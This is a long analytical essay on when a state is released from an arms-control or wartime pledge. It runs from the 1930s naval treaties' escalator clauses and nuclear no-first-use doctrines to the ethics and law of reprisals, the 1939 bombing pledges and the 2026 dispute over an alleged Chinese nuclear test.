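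Submarines were in a different category from destroyers, whose job was partly to hunt them. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936) reported that Japan wanted to keep about 16,000 tons of submarines above its cap of 52,700, and that the United States objected because a matching increase had to be in the same category. The United States suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself instead. *500.A15A3/1857*, a December memorandum by the American officials Turner and Dooman, records that Japan agreed. Japan's stated reason was "the present international situation", although the clause required new construction by an outsider. The Americans accepted this and called Japan the "sole judge" of its own security. The rule about categories therefore restrained Japan very little.

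Japan asked for less on cruisers. When Britain kept five that it should have scrapped, Japan kept one, of 3,120 tons, as its ambassador reported in Saito, *500.A15A3/1864*. The caps were due to expire on 31 December 1936, so the governments were arguing about ships they could freely keep from the next day. But the episode shows how a right to match can spread a local problem. Submarines in Europe led Britain to keep destroyers, and Japan responded with submarines in the Pacific.

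### Limits on the size of ships

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan walked out of the conference. The new treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage, and it required each party to tell the others what it planned to build.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. If any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan did not accept it, so the other parties could mount guns of up to 16 inches, but no larger.

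The treaty contained several other ways to loosen its limits, each with its own trigger and duration.

| Clause | Trigger | What a party could do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Cruiser building by any power that affected its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons; the others gained the same right | Until the treaty expired |
| Article 24 | The party went to war | Suspend any obligation, after naming it | Until a date agreed after the fighting |
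| Article 25 | An outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns, as far as its security required | Until the treaty expired |
| Article 26 | Some other change of circumstances | Depart from its announced building programme | The current year |

Under Article 25, the new escalator clause, a party had to state "precisely the nature and extent" of its proposed departure. The parties would then consult to try to keep departures to a minimum. After three months, any party, even one that had given no notice, could exceed the limits unless the parties had agreed otherwise. They could agree on a new limit during consultation, but no party could veto a departure.

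The clause let each party judge how much it needed, so a government could answer one slightly oversized ship with several much larger ones. The old limits did not return if the outsider scrapped its ship. After a war, by contrast, the parties had to consult about when the suspended obligations would resume.

### Japan's refusal and the 45,000-ton limit

In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons. His British, French and German colleagues all estimated 45,000 tons, according to a NavWeaps essay on American intelligence. On 5 February the three treaty powers asked Japan about its plans. In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain said it would assume that Japan was building ships over the limits unless Japan gave satisfactory assurances by 20 February.

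Japan refused within about a week. As reported in the Press Association's *Details Refused*, Japan complained that the question implied it had violated a treaty it had never signed. It saw no logic in treating silence as proof of large battleships, and offered instead to discuss limits on the total size of navies. Japan was right that it had broken no promise under the 1936 treaty, but Article 25 depended on what an outsider built, whether or not it was entitled to build it.

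The Japanese ambassador in London then asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to say that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits. It also wanted maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and a warning before Japan exceeded them. Johnson, an American diplomat, reported this in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, along with a French statement that France had been unable to confirm that Japan was building such ships.

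In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), also admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He therefore thought Article 25 was open to serious objection, but he believed that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security. That was a different trigger from the one in Article 25, which required an actual or authorised ship. Hull added that the United States did not want any upper limit on the size of its own battleships.

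Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March. Britain argued in its note that it had to regard the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. The American note also covered guns. France said that it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure, according to the Press Association's *Navy Strength*.

When the consultations opened, France feared that without a new ceiling the continental navies would build bigger battleships and might then exceed the limits on smaller ships too. The British admiral Lord Chatfield argued that even a high limit was better than none, as the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*. The United States gave way in early May and agreed to accept limits of 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, but if the others refused, each power would keep complete freedom. In the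 telegram *500.A15A5 Construction/167*, Hull described 45,000 tons as the lowest figure that American needs allowed, and said that the United States had agreed to a limit largely because of British arguments.

The three powers signed a protocol setting the new limit on 30 June. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the House of Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted, as Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938* (1938) records. He said Britain did not intend for the present to build a battleship over 40,000 tons, and hoped other European powers would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and the Soviet Union followed in July. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

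### Did the new limit contain the race?

The limited release restrained the treaty powers somewhat. They raised the limit for battleships by 10,000 tons, or 29 per cent, and left the limits for aircraft carriers and submarines unchanged. Consultation also changed American policy, since Hull had at first refused any ceiling. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, says that early American sketches for a faster battleship started at just over 49,000 tons, and that the navy then designed the Iowa class to the new limit.

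British restraint had a more practical cause. Wright notes that a 45,000-ton ship meeting British requirements would have been too wide for the navy's home dockyards. The design Britain chose came to about 40,550 tons, slightly more than Duff Cooper had promised.

The protocol could not restrain Japan, which was not a party to it. Navypedia's *YAMATO battleships* records that builders laid down the Yamato on 4 November 1937 and its sister ship Musashi on 29 March 1938, just before Britain and the United States gave notice. Each ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japanese naval circles told the press that American escalation would compel Japan to build bigger ships, but Japan was already building them. The suspicion behind the notices was therefore correct, though the treaty powers had badly underestimated the size of the ships. American naval intelligence still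 put them at 35,000 tons in October 1942, according to NavWeaps.

Germany had already cheated on the old limit with the battleship Bismarck, which it laid down in 1936. The ship displaced nearly 42,000 tons, which was within the new limit. In the summer of 1939 Germany began a class designed to displace more than 50,000 tons, well above the limit it had accepted a year earlier.

The treaty also did not limit the number of ships. While the governments argued about tonnage, the US Congress was considering an $800 million naval construction bill. War broke out in Europe fourteen months after the protocol, before Britain could finish any battleship that used the new allowance. The escalator clause kept Britain and the United States under a size limit, but it did not contain the wider race, because the most determined builders either had not joined the treaty or did not comply with it.

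### What releases a state from a nuclear pledge

Battleship size is measurable, so the naval powers could negotiate over a few thousand tons. States mostly limit release from nuclear pledges by specifying which event ends the restraint.

China gave its pledge in October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. It said it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", and it kept that policy in its arms-control white paper of November 2025. The pledge allows China to use nuclear weapons in reply to a nuclear attack, but not in reply to an invasion or a chemical attack. It doesn't depend on rivals making the same promise, which the United States has never done. China also promises unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The Pentagon doubts that the no-first-use pledge would hold in every case, and has suggested that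 China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces.

India's pledge has a wider exception. Under the doctrine its government published in January 2003, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, but it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after "a major attack" with biological or chemical weapons. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had strictly followed no first use but that the future would depend on circumstances. India has not published a replacement for the 2003 doctrine.

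India's nuclear doctrine sets much tighter limits on what triggers retaliation than on the retaliation itself. Under it, the response to a nuclear first strike will be "massive", so one small warhead used against Indian troops in the field could in theory lead India to attack cities. The government may think a threat of limited retaliation would tempt an enemy to try a limited attack. Critics doubt that India would carry out the threat of massive retaliation.

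The Soviet Union pledged in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993 because its conventional forces had become much weaker and it wanted nuclear weapons to make up for that. No rival had broken a matching pledge, because NATO's nuclear powers had refused to make one. Russia's current policy, from November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to attacks with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and against conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

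Russia's withdrawal of its general pledge not to use nuclear weapons first did not free it to use them first against China. In 1994 the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and they repeated the promise in their 2001 friendship treaty.

The United States has not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first, but since 1978 it has given assurances to states without nuclear weapons. The early versions covered members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), except a state that attacked the United States or its allies in association with a nuclear power. In 2010 the government replaced that exception with a condition, promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members that are "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated this wording, and no later published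 review appears to have replaced it.

The condition concerns a state's own nuclear conduct, not an attack on anyone. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, which requires it to account for its nuclear material. On that finding, Iran fell outside the American assurance. The wording implies that a state regains protection once it complies again, but does not specify who decides whether it has. Britain's similar assurance excludes only states in "material breach" of their non-proliferation obligations, so a state that merely files a report late should keep its protection.

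### Can breaking one promise release a party from another?

India and the United States both allow conduct other than a nuclear attack to end their restraint on using nuclear weapons. If a state attacks India with gas, which nearly all states have promised not to use, India may consider itself free to use nuclear weapons. A state that hides nuclear material from inspectors loses the protection of an American promise not to attack it with nuclear weapons, even if it has no such weapons and has attacked nobody.

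The American condition is easier to defend as part of an exchange. Non-nuclear members of the NPT gave up the bomb, and many of them asked for assurances that nuclear powers would not attack them with it. A state that secretly pursues a bomb is breaking the commitment the assurance was meant to reward. India's exception ties its nuclear pledge to a separate commitment. India gave up chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not mention that pledge. But India wrote the exception into the pledge from the start, so invoking the exception would not break its word.

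If a state lost the American assurance, the United States would still need a legal right to use force against it, such as self-defence, and would have to obey the laws of war.

The case for India's exception rests on deterrence. India destroyed its declared chemical weapons by 2009 and cannot answer a gas attack in kind. An enemy already losing a war might not fear India's conventional forces, but it might fear a possible nuclear reply. Without the threat of nuclear retaliation, a government could also be more reluctant to give up gas and germ weapons. Supporters cite President George H. W. Bush's warning to Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

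Bush's advisers later revealed that he had privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) that threatening nuclear retaliation is dangerous even if it makes a chemical attack less likely, because a leader who is attacked anyway may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect the credibility of later threats.

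The exception also creates new ways to start a nuclear war by mistake. Investigators may need weeks to tell a germ attack from a natural outbreak, and longer to identify who was responsible. India does not define a "major" attack, so an enemy can't be sure how large a chemical attack would trigger the exception. And a rival that fears nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack by one of its commanders has more reason to keep its own nuclear forces on alert.

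American policy since 2010 has treated chemical and biological weapons differently. A non-nuclear state that complies with the NPT keeps its assurance against nuclear attack even if it uses gas, though under the 2010 review it would face the prospect of a "devastating conventional military response". In the same review, the United States reserved the right to reconsider the assurance if biological weapons became dangerous enough. That distinction is sensible, because troops with masks can survive most gas attacks, while an engineered disease might kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. The case for India's exception is therefore weaker for gas than for germs, though uncertainty about who released a disease makes nuclear retaliation hard to justify for biological attacks too.

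## May a party retaliate in kind when the victims did not commit the breach?

If India answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, as its doctrine allows, many of the people it killed would have had no part in the attack. When a government breaks its word, retaliation in kind often harms its conscripts, prisoners or townspeople. People in the rival's cities, like an ally that relied on the pledge, have done nothing wrong, and their right not to be killed existed before any pledge.

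### The conditions for a reprisal

Moir (2024), in *Reserving the objectionable*, quotes the traditional conditions for a belligerent reprisal from Britain's military manual. The enemy must first have committed a serious and plainly unlawful act. The injured state must be trying to make the enemy obey the law again, so it may not retaliate if the enemy has expressed regret, promised not to repeat the act and taken steps to punish the people responsible. It must try other reasonable means first and give reasonable warning. The highest level of government must make the decision and announce the reprisal publicly so that the enemy knows the reason. The reprisal must be in proportion to the original violation and stop when the enemy stops.

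These conditions resemble those for peacetime countermeasures, but states have seldom met them in full. Britain, for instance, attacked with gas at Loos in 1915 without demanding that Germany stop using it.

Lawyers also disagree about what the response should be proportionate to. Under the British manual, it may not be significantly worse than the original violation, even if nothing milder would work. The legal scholars McDougal and Feliciano would allow whatever it reasonably takes to make the enemy stop, a view Walzer (1977) criticises in *Just and Unjust Wars*. If an enemy has shot 80 prisoners, their test might permit a state to shoot 200 in return, or only ten. In the Second World War, German forces often shot ten hostages for every German whom partisans had killed. Walzer notes that this practice was universally condemned, partly because many of the partisans' attacks had not broken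 the rules of war.

### Whom the treaties protect

Governments have since prohibited retaliation against most of the possible victims. The Geneva Convention of 1929 banned reprisals against prisoners of war. The conventions of 1949 extended the ban to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians under enemy occupation, but not to civilians in their own country. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extended it to those civilians, their property, their means of survival and the natural environment.

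A state that has joined all these treaties may direct reprisals only at enemy forces and military objectives, which it may attack anyway. A reprisal can then change only the method of attack, for example by using a weapon that a treaty bans. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not use gas even in reprisal.

When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it kept a right to retaliate. It accepted the articles protecting civilians on the basis that an enemy would "scrupulously observe" them too. If the enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain may take measures that the articles forbid, but only to make the enemy stop. The government must first give a formal warning and take the decision at the highest level. Its response must not be disproportionate and must end when the violations do. Britain also promised to do nothing that the 1949 conventions forbid, so the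 reservation doesn't apply to prisoners or people under British occupation, though Moir reads it as covering families living in an enemy's cities.

Moir argues that Britain's reservation is invalid because protecting civilians is too central to the treaty's purpose for a state to opt out. Yet no other party objected, which he attributes mainly to slow ministries and a lack of interest. A government that expected to fight Britain also had little reason to object. It could keep the reservation from applying by not attacking British civilians, and an objection might suggest that it planned to attack them.

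### The Kupreškić judgment

In April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići and killed more than a hundred Muslims. At the trial of six men before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the defence suggested that the attacks on Muslims were justifiable because Muslims were attacking Croats in the same way. In a January 2000 decision, printed in part in ICTY's *Charges* (2000), the judges held that this was irrelevant. They reasoned that each side owes compliance with the basic rules of war to the whole international community, not in exchange for its enemy's compliance, so one side's crimes don't cancel the other's duties.

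The judges then found that customary law bans reprisals against civilians, even for states that had not joined the 1977 protocol. They conceded that states had not established such a ban through consistent practice. They relied instead on the Martens clause, a passage in treaties on war since 1899 that invokes humanity and the public conscience. They also cited a 1970 UN resolution, the many ratifications of the protocol, and how few governments had claimed a right to such reprisals in the previous fifty years. Iraq had claimed one in its war with Iran, while France and Britain had done so only hypothetically.

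The judgment's moral objection is that reprisals harm people who did not commit the crime and who may share only a nationality and a government with those who did. The judges accepted that reprisals might once have had some justification, when states had almost no other way to enforce the rules, but thought that prosecutions now offered an alternative.

*Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, and the ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* argues that the tribunal decided what the customary rule should be instead of identifying an existing one. The tribunal didn't need the customary rule to decide the case, because Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the protocol. Britain still denies that custom bans all reprisals against civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because it thought giving up reprisals would remove a "significant deterrent" that protected civilians.

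Scott Sagan and the lawyer Allen Weiner argued in 2021 that the ban on reprisals against civilians now binds the United States as customary law. Christopher Ford, a former American official, replied in New Paradigms Forum that the statements they read as withdrawing the American objection came before the government explained that objection. He added that US Army legal handbooks still described reprisals as lawful under the traditional conditions. This shows that the American position has been fairly consistent, though it doesn't make the position right.

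The tribunal's faith in prosecution is also open to doubt. Its judgment came almost seven years after the attack on Ahmići, and Moir notes that trials after a war often give little immediate help to a state whose people are dying. Francesco Romani, closing the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series* in 2025, argues that even better courts would not replace reprisals, because states use them to keep the two sides' rights and duties equal, not to enforce the law. Lord Kitchener's aim in 1915 of removing a "disadvantage" fits that description. Romani does not defend the practice, and he stresses that the people it targets suffer for whatever equality it achieves.

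### The prisoners at Annecy

Walzer tests the morality of reprisals on a case where most readers will sympathise with those who carried one out. In the summer of 1944, German forces in France were executing captured Resistance fighters as rebels, although they wore insignia and carried their weapons openly. The French Provisional Government protested and threatened reprisals, but the Germans did not recognise that government and refused to accept its protest. That August, German soldiers in the south began surrendering to the Resistance in large numbers.

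The Resistance command at Annecy then learned that the Germans had executed 80 French prisoners and were about to execute more. It decided to shoot 80 of its own prisoners. The Red Cross obtained a delay and asked the Germans to treat captured fighters as prisoners of war. After six days without a reply, the Resistance shot the 80 men. The Germans apparently executed no more partisans after that, though Walzer cautions that their army was in difficulty and had other reasons to change its conduct.

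The Resistance had met most of the traditional conditions. It was responding to a crime, it had given a warning and waited, and it killed no more people than the Germans had. The 1929 convention already made the shootings illegal, but Walzer asks whether they would have been right without it. He concludes that they were murder. The prisoners were disarmed, so they were no longer military targets. If the Resistance suspected some of them of killing captured fighters, it should have put those men on trial. The rest had done nothing to deserve punishment, and killing them used their lives as a means of deterrence.

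Walzer also argues that the Resistance still had alternatives. It could have published the names of Germans involved in the executions and threatened to try them as war criminals, or raided the prisons where the Germans were holding its fighters. If a raid failed, the Resistance could only try again. He wonders why nobody in such a case hides the prisoners and announces their deaths, since the rules of war allow deception.

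Some Resistance fighters would have died in raids, and the Germans might have gone on shooting prisoners in the meantime. Walzer accepts this because he thinks the fighters may risk their own lives but have no right to sacrifice their prisoners. He still thinks the Germans were guiltier, because they broke the rules for military advantage, while the French did so to restore them.

Walzer accepts some reprisals against soldiers. They are already legitimate targets, and he argues that only an agreement between states protects them from a particular weapon, such as gas. If one side breaks the agreement, the other may use the weapon in return, provided that its response is proportionate and aims to restore the ban. He therefore defends Churchill's threat to answer German gas with gas. The argument assumes that the gas affects only soldiers, but wind may carry it to civilians.

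Walzer also gives property less protection than life. In December 1968 two Palestinian gunmen attacked an Israeli airliner in Athens and killed a passenger. Two days later Israeli commandos landed at Beirut airport, moved people to safety and destroyed 13 aircraft belonging to airlines licensed in Lebanon. Walzer approves of the raid because it killed nobody and responded to an attack by a group based in Beirut, though he admits it would be hard to defend if the Lebanese government could not have controlled the group. He condemns Israel's 1953 raid on the Jordanian village of Khibye, which killed more than forty villagers.

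On Walzer's view, then, the effect of a breach depends on whom the pledge protects. If A promised not to use W against B's troops, B's own use of W might free A to use it against them. But if the promise protected B's towns, B's breach would not end A's duty to the people living there, which existed before the promise.

### If the rules of war are a contract

That older duty would be less secure if the rules of war were themselves a contract. The philosophers Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman argue in *War by Agreement* (2019) that they are. They accept that, without an agreement, soldiers fighting a just war would have rights that their enemies lacked, but they argue that states have exchanged those unequal rights for a common set of rules because doing so benefits them all.

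Their chapter *When the Agreement Collapses* treats the consequences of a breach as part of the same contract. Because no international body can enforce the rules, the parties have the right to answer violations with violations of their own. These must be cautious and restrained, and the retaliating party must keep trying to restore the other side's commitment to the broken rule.

Benbaji and Statman divide the breaches that call for retaliation into three kinds: violations of a rule that exists only by convention, such as a ban on a certain weapon; attacks on civilians who bear responsibility for the war effort, such as politicians or party members; and indiscriminate attacks on civilians. They permit retaliation in kind for all three, whereas Walzer, roughly, permits it only for the first. They argue that decent states that also care about their own people would agree to this in advance,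 because a state that expects to suffer heavily for a violation is less likely to commit one.

The hardest case for this argument is a child killed in a retaliatory raid. A rule that deterred attacks on cities may have made her safer before the war, but she never agreed to it, and it no longer protects her once deterrence has failed. A government can waive its own right to complain, but it is much harder to see how it could waive a citizen's right to life.

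Burri raises a different problem in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?* (2022). She imagines two neighbours who allow each other to hold noisy parties until midnight but also give up the right to call the police if a party goes on later. If they care about the midnight limit, it is odd that they make it so hard to enforce. Likewise, if states wanted to ban wars of aggression, it is odd that they agreed to hold the victim to the same rules of fighting as the aggressor.

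One explanation for equal rules is that they prevent the violence from escalating. Burri replies that an agreement made under the threat of unjust violence has no moral force of its own, just as a neighbour who agreed not to call the police in order to protect her dog may call them once the dog has died. She thinks equal rules make more sense if both sides are acting in good faith and are only mistaken about who is in the right. But then the contract doesn't morally bind a victim whose enemy knowingly started an unjust war. The victim could be free of it before the enemy had bombed any towns, and the enemy's civilians would have only the rights they had without a contract.

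### What people can lose through their own conduct

On the individual-rights view, a person's rights don't depend on how their government behaves. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* (2007) that people lose their right not to be killed when they are themselves responsible for a wrong. A woman who fights off a murderer threatens his life, but she keeps that right because she is defending herself justly. By the same reasoning, a baker in B's capital does not lose that right when B's generals order an attack.

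The lawyer Françoise Hampson has resisted this conclusion. As Moir reports, she suggested that civilians have a "dual character", innocent as individuals but also members of a community who share responsibility for its acts. McMahan points out that someone defending himself may strike any part of an attacker's body. If a state were like a person and its citizens merely parts of it, the victim of its attack could kill any of them, whether or not the attacking state had bombed anyone first. Moir similarly objects that Hampson's argument would justify a first strike on civilians as easily as a reprisal.

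McMahan's own view gives some people less protection than Walzer's does. He thinks that if a few civilians bear significant responsibility for an unjust war, it could sometimes be right to kill them. But he wants the law to ban all intentional attacks on civilians, because the unjust side would claim any exception for itself and the just side would apply it too widely.

McMahan also thinks that prisoners who fought for a just cause keep their moral right to live. But when prisoners who fought for an unjust cause endanger their captors simply by staying alive, he thinks only convention protects them, and their own side's violation of it could in principle make them liable to be killed in reprisal. The Germans at Annecy had fought for an unjust cause, but nothing in Walzer's account suggests that guarding them put the Resistance in danger, so McMahan's exception doesn't clearly cover them.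 McMahan also says he agrees with much of what Walzer concludes about reprisals in practice.

### The case from deterrence

A consequentialist would ask whether shooting the 80 prisoners saved more people than it killed. If the Germans would otherwise have executed several hundred more fighters, the shootings might have been justified, and shooting only ten might have been better still. Lawyers who defend reprisals usually base their case more on the threat than on the act. The British military lawyer G. I. A. D. Draper thought that fear of reprisals had done more for the laws of war than reprisals themselves.

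But it is hard to prove that fear of reprisal prevented crimes, because those crimes never happened. A government also can't rely forever on a threat that it never means to carry out, because its enemy may notice. Moir finds wide agreement that the more likely result of carrying out the threat is escalation, with each side calling its latest attack a response to the other's. A consequentialist might therefore support an absolute ban even while believing that an occasional reprisal would save lives. McMahan's case for protecting all civilians in law relies partly on this reasoning.

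### The bombing pledges of 1939

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt (1939) asked the governments that might be drawn into the war to declare that they would "under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air. He worded the promise as absolute but made it conditional on all their opponents observing the same rules, and the replies emphasised the condition.

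France answered the same day. According to a telegram from the American ambassador, Bullitt (1939), France had ordered its forces to bomb only military objectives, but reserved the right to take any action it considered appropriate if the enemy did not observe the same limits. The British government (1939) sent Washington a joint declaration with a similar clause on 3 September. Hitler, as quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Air Bombing* (1939), agreed "unconditionally" to a public declaration, then said that his order to attack only military targets would last only if his opponents complied.

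By then German aircraft had already attacked Polish towns. A British minister later told Parliament that they had bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, two days before Hitler's reply (Hansard, 1943). In mid-September the German high command announced that it would break resistance in Polish towns with every means it had. According to a telegram published by the State Department (1939), it argued that the Poles had turned the towns into war areas by shelling Warsaw themselves and calling on civilians to fight. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took the announcement as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt.

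Germany wanted to overcome the defence of the towns and did not offer to spare them if Poland corrected some violation, so it was not claiming a reprisal in the traditional sense. Even if some Polish civilians had taken up arms, that would have made only those civilians targets. On 25 September hundreds of German aircraft bombed Warsaw, killing thousands of people, and the city surrendered within days.

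On 16 September, Germany promised Britain and France not to bomb open cities if its opponents refrained, according to the Gisborne Herald (1939). Britain and France had bombers that could reach German cities in large numbers, whereas Poland had very few. This fits an explanation based on deterrence, although Germany also had good reason to avoid a bombing campaign in the west while its army was fighting in Poland. Roosevelt could only ask the belligerents to renew their orders against bombing civilians, as he did in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*.

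The wording of the British and French declaration probably released both governments from their pledge that September. The release applied if the enemy failed to observe "any of the restrictions" in the declaration, which also covered submarines and gas, and the victims did not have to be British or French. A German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September, so Britain could have claimed freedom to bomb German towns because of a sinking in the Atlantic. It did not use that freedom, partly because the government feared German retaliation. For the next eight months, its bombers mostly attacked ships and dropped leaflets over Germany.

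On 14 May 1940 German aircraft bombed the centre of Rotterdam while officers from both sides were negotiating the city's surrender. The attack killed about 850 people, by a common estimate. Burning down the centre was hardly justified, though Germany could say that Dutch troops were still defending the city. The next day the British war cabinet authorised attacks on Germany east of the Rhine, and that night about a hundred bombers set out for oil plants, railways and other targets in the Ruhr.

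The bombing of Rotterdam made Britain's decision to bomb Germany easier to defend, but the raids were not really a reprisal. Ministers hoped to damage German industry and draw German aircraft away from the battle in France. They did not offer to stop the raids if Germany spared other cities. Benbaji and Statman might have allowed Britain a restrained attack on a German town to get Germany to follow the rule again, but their account doesn't justify a campaign with a different purpose.

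The targets matter more on Walzer's view. In June 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that deliberately bombing civilians was against international law. The 1939 declaration repeated that duty and added a stricter limit, under which British forces would attack only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word". Germany's breach could release Britain from the stricter limit, allowing it to bomb an oil plant that supplied the German army, but not from its duty to the people who lived nearby.

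British bomber crews could seldom tell military targets from civilian areas at night. An official study in 1941 found that only one in three aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

The 1939 release clause put no limit on retaliation, since it let Britain take whatever action it considered appropriate for as long as it liked. The 1998 reservation is much narrower, and a sinking at sea would not trigger it. But it would still let Britain attack civilians who had no part in the enemy's crime, which neither Walzer nor McMahan could accept.

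Walzer allows that a state may face a danger so extreme that it has to violate innocent people's rights. He insists that an enemy's particular crimes don't create such an emergency, and that calling the violations reprisals is misleading. If the danger of defeat by Nazi Germany could ever have justified bombing German homes, it would have done so even if Hitler had never replied to Roosevelt.

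## How sure must a party be that its rival has broken the pledge?

Even those who defend reprisals require a real violation, and a government often has to decide before it can be sure one has happened. If satellite pictures show something under a tarpaulin near B's border, A could mistakenly deploy W when B has deployed nothing, or mistakenly hold back when B's W is already in place. How sure A needs to be depends on which mistake would do more harm.

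### A simple standard of proof

Let *C* be the cost of needless release and *L* the loss from continued restraint after a real breach. (*C* here is a cost, not A's ally.) If *p* is the probability that B has broken its pledge, A's expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C* if it acts as though released and *pL* if it holds back. Release therefore pays when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

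*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, A should treat itself as released once a breach is more likely than not. If needless release does three times as much harm as misplaced restraint, A needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. If misplaced restraint does nine times as much harm as needless release, anything above 10 per cent is enough. Hobbes's willingness to release A on reasonable suspicion makes most sense in that last case, where misplaced restraint could destroy A.

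A can use the formula to judge when acting on a suspicion is a good bet, but not whether a breach would release A from its pledge.

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating. A's sensors raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time if B is cheating and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, B cheats in 100, and the sensors raise an alarm in 90 of them. B complies in the other 900, and the sensors raise a false alarm in 45. So 90 of the 135 alarms are real, and after one alarm A should be 67 per cent sure that B is cheating. That is less than the 75 per cent A needs if *C* is three times *L*.

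Catching more breaches would hardly help. If A's sensors caught every breach but kept the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, one alarm would make A only 69 per cent sure of a breach. If A instead cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, there would be nine false alarms for every 90 real ones, and one alarm would make A 91 per cent sure.

How sure A should be after an alarm also depends on what A believed beforehand. With the original sensors, a minister who began at 15 per cent should be 76 per cent sure after the alarm, and one who began at 5 per cent should be only 49 per cent sure. They could disagree about deploying W without either misreading the evidence. A second alarm from an independent sensor would raise A's confidence from 67 to 97 per cent, but a second report based on the same satellite picture would add nothing.

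### What the calculation leaves out

The formula applies when A must choose now. Suppose instead that an inspection could settle the question in a month, and that A would lose a tenth of *L* by waiting if B is cheating. If A is 91 per cent sure that B is cheating, and *C* is three times *L*, immediate release has an expected loss of about 0.27*L*, against 0.09*L* for waiting. A should therefore wait for the inspection, even though its confidence is above the threshold for release. The case for waiting is weaker if B can use the month to move the evidence or to gain a lead that A could never close.

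A also has more than two options. It could put its crews on alert or build launch sites, which would reduce *L* without breaking its pledge. The size of the suspected breach matters too, because a small breach is usually harder to detect but does less harm if missed. If A counts only its own losses from a needless deployment, and not those of B's townspeople or an ally, it will set the threshold too low. Over many years, even good sensors will produce some false alarms, which affects how severe each response should be.

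### The accusations about nuclear testing

The current dispute over nuclear testing depends on evidence of this kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, so the nuclear powers refrain from testing largely under separate national moratoria, as they did in 1958–61. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In a television interview a few days later, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, he said that Russia and China were testing deep underground and that "we're gonna test also".

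On 6 February 2026, State Department Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno alleged that China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, he said China had hidden it by decoupling, or exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The alleged yield was about ten tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

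On 17 February, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told NPR that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But he thought a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station.

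The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said on 6 February that its network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February it added, consistently with its first statement, that the network had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart that day, but that it could not tell from these data what had caused them. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, fifty times the alleged yield, so its failure to identify a test is weak evidence against a much smaller one. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that a search of geological databases found no seismic event at the site that day, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

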